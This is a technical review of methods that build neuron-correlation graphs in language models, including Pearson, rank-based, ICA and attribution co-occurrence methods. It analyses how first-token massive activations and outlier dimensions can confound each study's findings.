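Gurnee and colleagues left out padding, BOS and newline tokens, but they do not state whether every 512-token context began with a BOS token. GPT-2 has its massive activations on whichever token comes first, so if a context began with an ordinary word, those activations would have been included. They also give 105 neurons that respond to the BOS token as an example of universal neurons (neurons with a close match in other models) that appear to be duplicated. They don't explain how neurons that respond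 to an excluded token came to count as universal.

The baseline, which repeats the search with random mixtures of neurons, gives some protection against false matches. Suppose all 4,096 neurons in a layer have a variance of 1 and rise by 100 on the extreme tokens. A random mixture of them then typically shifts by about 100 of its own standard deviations, so the baseline rises too and cancels the false match. But if only two neurons rise by 100, a typical mixture shifts by about two standard deviations, and the baseline would not cancel the false match.

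Universal neurons usually had very high kurtosis in their inputs to the nonlinear function, whereas other neurons had values near 3, as in a normal distribution. The follow-up work suggests that many of these universal neurons respond to content, although spikes could also produce high kurtosis. Some fire on a single letter (18 of 26 letters had such a neuron), and others on a particular word, a comma just before the current token, or medical text.

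A rank-based search would probably have missed many of these sparse neurons, because ranking gives so little weight to rare firing. For such neurons, Pearson's correlation with the extreme tokens excluded is a better choice than rank correlation over all tokens.

### One graph for each text

Zheng and colleagues compute a separate Pearson matrix for every text. They then train a probe, a small predictor, to estimate from the matrix how well the model predicts that text, as measured by perplexity. In three models with up to half a billion parameters, linear probes explained 85–86% of the variation in perplexity, compared with 40–42% for linear probes that used the activations themselves. When the graphs built from these matrices kept only 1% of their edges, probes still explained over 60%.

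The formula includes the first token, and the paper doesn't test what happens without it. Including it could make sequence length a confounder. If two unrelated dimensions both rise by 100 standard deviations on the first token, their correlation is 0.97 in a text of 256 tokens and 0.91 in one of 1,024. A probe could partly infer a text's length from such edges, and longer texts tend to have lower perplexity because the model has more context. Using texts of equal length would rule this out.

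The study also found a stable core of hubs in two Qwen2.5 models. Of the 50 dimensions with the most connections in the average graph, nearly 40 were also hubs in the graph of every text. Either a shift that all texts share on their first token or real specialisation among the dimensions that doesn't depend on the text could produce such hubs. Recomputing the graphs without that token would help separate the two explanations.

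Setting the 1% of dimensions with the most connections (the hubs) to zero lowered accuracy on MMLU by 45–70% in five models, while zeroing randomly chosen dimensions lowered it by less than 1%. The larger drop doesn't show that the connections themselves matter, because zeroing just four massive activations can ruin a model. But zeroing the dimensions with the highest activations did less damage than zeroing the hubs, so the hubs are not simply the dimensions with the largest values.

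### Counting strongly correlated pairs

Singh and Sajjad use correlation to measure redundancy. They wanted to know whether more neurons carry the same information after quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. They counted the neuron pairs with an absolute correlation above 0.8:

| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 907,352 | 748,867 | 781,583 |
| Llama-2-7B | 21,644 | 24,124 | 23,315 |

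Counts of correlated pairs can exaggerate differences between models, because the number of pairs in a group grows with the square of the group's size. A single group of about 1,350 neurons that all correlate with each other would account for every correlated pair in the 16-bit Phi-2, and a group of about 210 would do so in Llama-2-7B. Phi-2 has 42 times as many pairs, but its hypothetical group is only about six times as large.

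The paper does not state which tokens were used to compute the correlations, and this choice matters because the prompts are so short. If the first token made up one token in 20, two otherwise unrelated neurons would pass the 0.8 threshold if both shifted by only about nine standard deviations on that token. Every prompt also begins with the same instruction. Because these models process text from left to right, the instruction's tokens have the same activations in every prompt. Pooling all tokens would therefore fill a considerable part of the sample with a few repeated vectors, and these alone could make neurons correlate strongly.

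### Networks from independent components

Independent component analysis (ICA), a standard method in brain imaging, treats the recorded activity as a mixture of independent sources. It centres and whitens the data, then searches for directions along which the distribution of values is as far from normal as possible. Each direction defines a component, and the units with large weights in that component form a "functional network".

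A direction with a rare spike still has a non-normal distribution after whitening. A common version of ICA measures the average of $\log\cosh(y)$ over tokens, where $y$ is the standardised value along a direction. This average is 0.37 for a normal distribution, but about 0.07 for a normally distributed neuron with one value in 1,000 raised by 100 standard deviations. ICA is therefore likely to pick out such a direction as a source. Neither ICA study tests whether any of its networks reflects the first token.

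Liu, Gao and colleagues extracted ten networks from each dataset and masked their units, which made up less than 2% of the total in GPT-2. Accuracy on SST-2, a test of recognising positive and negative film reviews, fell from 91.6% to 54.4%. Masking a random 15% of the units left accuracy at 90.8%. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, masking the networks reduced scores on all seven tasks to below 2%.

The units in these networks are clearly important, but the experiment doesn't show that they belong together. Masking a random set of units controls for how many units are masked, but not for how important they are. A stricter control would mask equally important units drawn from different networks.

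The networks recurred less consistently in larger models. In GPT-2, nearly every network from the pooled texts had at least a loose match in individual texts from all four datasets. In ChatGLM3-6B, five of the ten networks had no match at all. The researchers suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, and that ten components are therefore too few.

Liu, Ning and colleagues extract 64 networks from each of two models, average the activity of each network's units at every token, and compare the resulting sequences with Spearman's correlation. They prefer it to Pearson's because they care whether the activity of two networks rises and falls together, not whether the values are similar.

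Ranking at this stage can't correct the grouping, because ICA has already chosen the units. An outlier dimension can also dominate the average before the ranking. If a network has 20 unrelated units, each with a standard deviation of 1, and an outlier dimension with a standard deviation of 88, the average of all 21 has a correlation of 0.999 with the outlier dimension alone. Standardising the units before averaging would prevent this.

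The rank-based method separated unrelated models better than CKA did. ChatGLM2-6B and Llama 3 8B, which different companies trained independently, scored 0.91 on CKA but 0.32 on the rank-based method. The two methods differ in much more than the use of ranks, so the result doesn't show how much the ranks contributed.

### Counting how often neurons matter together

Goodfire's researchers avoid correlating activations altogether. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts, and examined only the last token of each prompt. For every neuron with activation $h$, they computed the attribution score

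$$a = \left|\,h\,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat{y})}{\partial h}\,\right|,$$

where $p(\hat{y})$ is the probability of the model's top prediction. The score approximates how much the log probability would change if they set the neuron to zero. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers, or 150 neurons per prompt.

The next step counts how often each pair of neurons appears among these 150. Popular neurons often appear together by chance, so the researchers convert each count into a z-score, which measures how far it exceeds the count expected from the two neurons' individual frequencies. If neurons $i$ and $j$ appear in fractions $p_i$ and $p_j$ of $N$ prompts, and together in $n_{ij}$ prompts, a standard version of the score is

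$$z_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij}-N p_i p_j}{\sqrt{N\,p_i(1-p_i)\,p_j(1-p_j)}} = \sqrt{N}\;r_{ij},$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the Pearson correlation of two columns that contain 1 when the neuron is in the top five and 0 otherwise. The method is thus close to an ordinary correlation after a very severe form of clipping. A prompt adds at most one to a pair's count, whether an attribution is just large enough to make the top five or a thousand times larger.

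The researchers keep an edge between two neurons if they appear together at least five times and the z-score is at least 8. With ten million prompts, a z-score of 8 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.0025. This low threshold suits rare neurons. Two neurons that each appear in 1,000 prompts would be expected to appear together 0.1 times by chance, so five joint appearances give a z-score of about 15.

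Very frequent neurons can pass the same threshold with only a weak association. Two neurons that each appear in half of the prompts should appear together 2.5 million times by chance, and exceeding that count by only 0.25% is enough for an edge. Binary selection limits how much one prompt can contribute, but not how often a neuron is selected. In this respect, very frequent neurons are more like outlier dimensions than massive activations.

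The study found 17 "always on" neurons, each in the top five on more than 20% of prompts, and removed them from the groups. It kept them active when testing whether a group is sufficient, because deleting neurons that so many predictions rely on could make almost any group fail.

The Leiden algorithm then divides the graph into groups. Its resolution setting determines roughly how high the average z-score within a group must be. The researchers pooled the results of six settings from 32 to 1,024, which correspond to correlations of about 0.01 to 0.32 by the formula above. They kept groups of up to 128 neurons. Each run assigns a neuron to only one group, although some neurons probably have several roles.

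The researchers tested the groups on another ten million prompts by setting neurons to zero in some or all of the layers a group spans. They measured the change in the model's predictions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. A group explains a prompt if it passes three tests in the same layers:

- Removing the group changes the prediction substantially (a divergence of at least 0.7).
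- Removing all feed-forward neurons in those layers except the "always on" ones does so too.
- Keeping only the group and the "always on" neurons in those layers largely preserves the prediction (a divergence of at most 0.2).

The groups explained at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of prompts, at least four layers' on 8.7%, and at least twelve layers' on 3.3%. Groups of at most 16 neurons explained at least one layer's contribution on 6.7% of prompts. Removing the six neurons that promote words starting with a vowel after "an" gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only these six and four "always on" neurons, out of 86,016 in the same layers, gave 0.053.

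These tests are stronger evidence for a group than a high correlation, since they check what the neurons do together. The other 90% of prompts may also have such groups. The method examines only the last token, so it misses groups whose neurons work at different positions, and the results depend on the choice of prompts.

### How much do the groups depend on the measure?

None of the neuron studies above compares Pearson, rank-based and clipped graphs of the same model, so these studies don't show how often the groups differ in the way the four-unit example predicts.

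The closest experiment is Goodfire's comparison of eight ways to choose the top five neurons, which used one million prompts and kept the clustering method and causal tests the same. The table shows five of the eight scores and a baseline made by shuffling neurons between groups within each layer.

| Score for choosing neurons | Prompts explained by the first 10,000 groups |
|---|---|
| Activation times gradient (the main method) | 9.94% |
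| Standardised activation times gradient | 9.04% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |
| Shuffled groups | 2.91% |

Standardising the activations made little difference, but leaving out the gradient made a large one. Groups based on activation alone did no better than shuffled groups. However, the shuffled baseline is fairly hard to beat because it reuses neurons that the main method already selected for their influence.

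The tests also favour scores that include the gradient, because both the tests and the gradient concern neurons' effect on the model's prediction. Neurons that are active together may represent the same content without jointly determining the next word. A researcher looking for neurons that do a job together may therefore gain more from measuring their influence on the prediction than from removing spikes from a correlation matrix.
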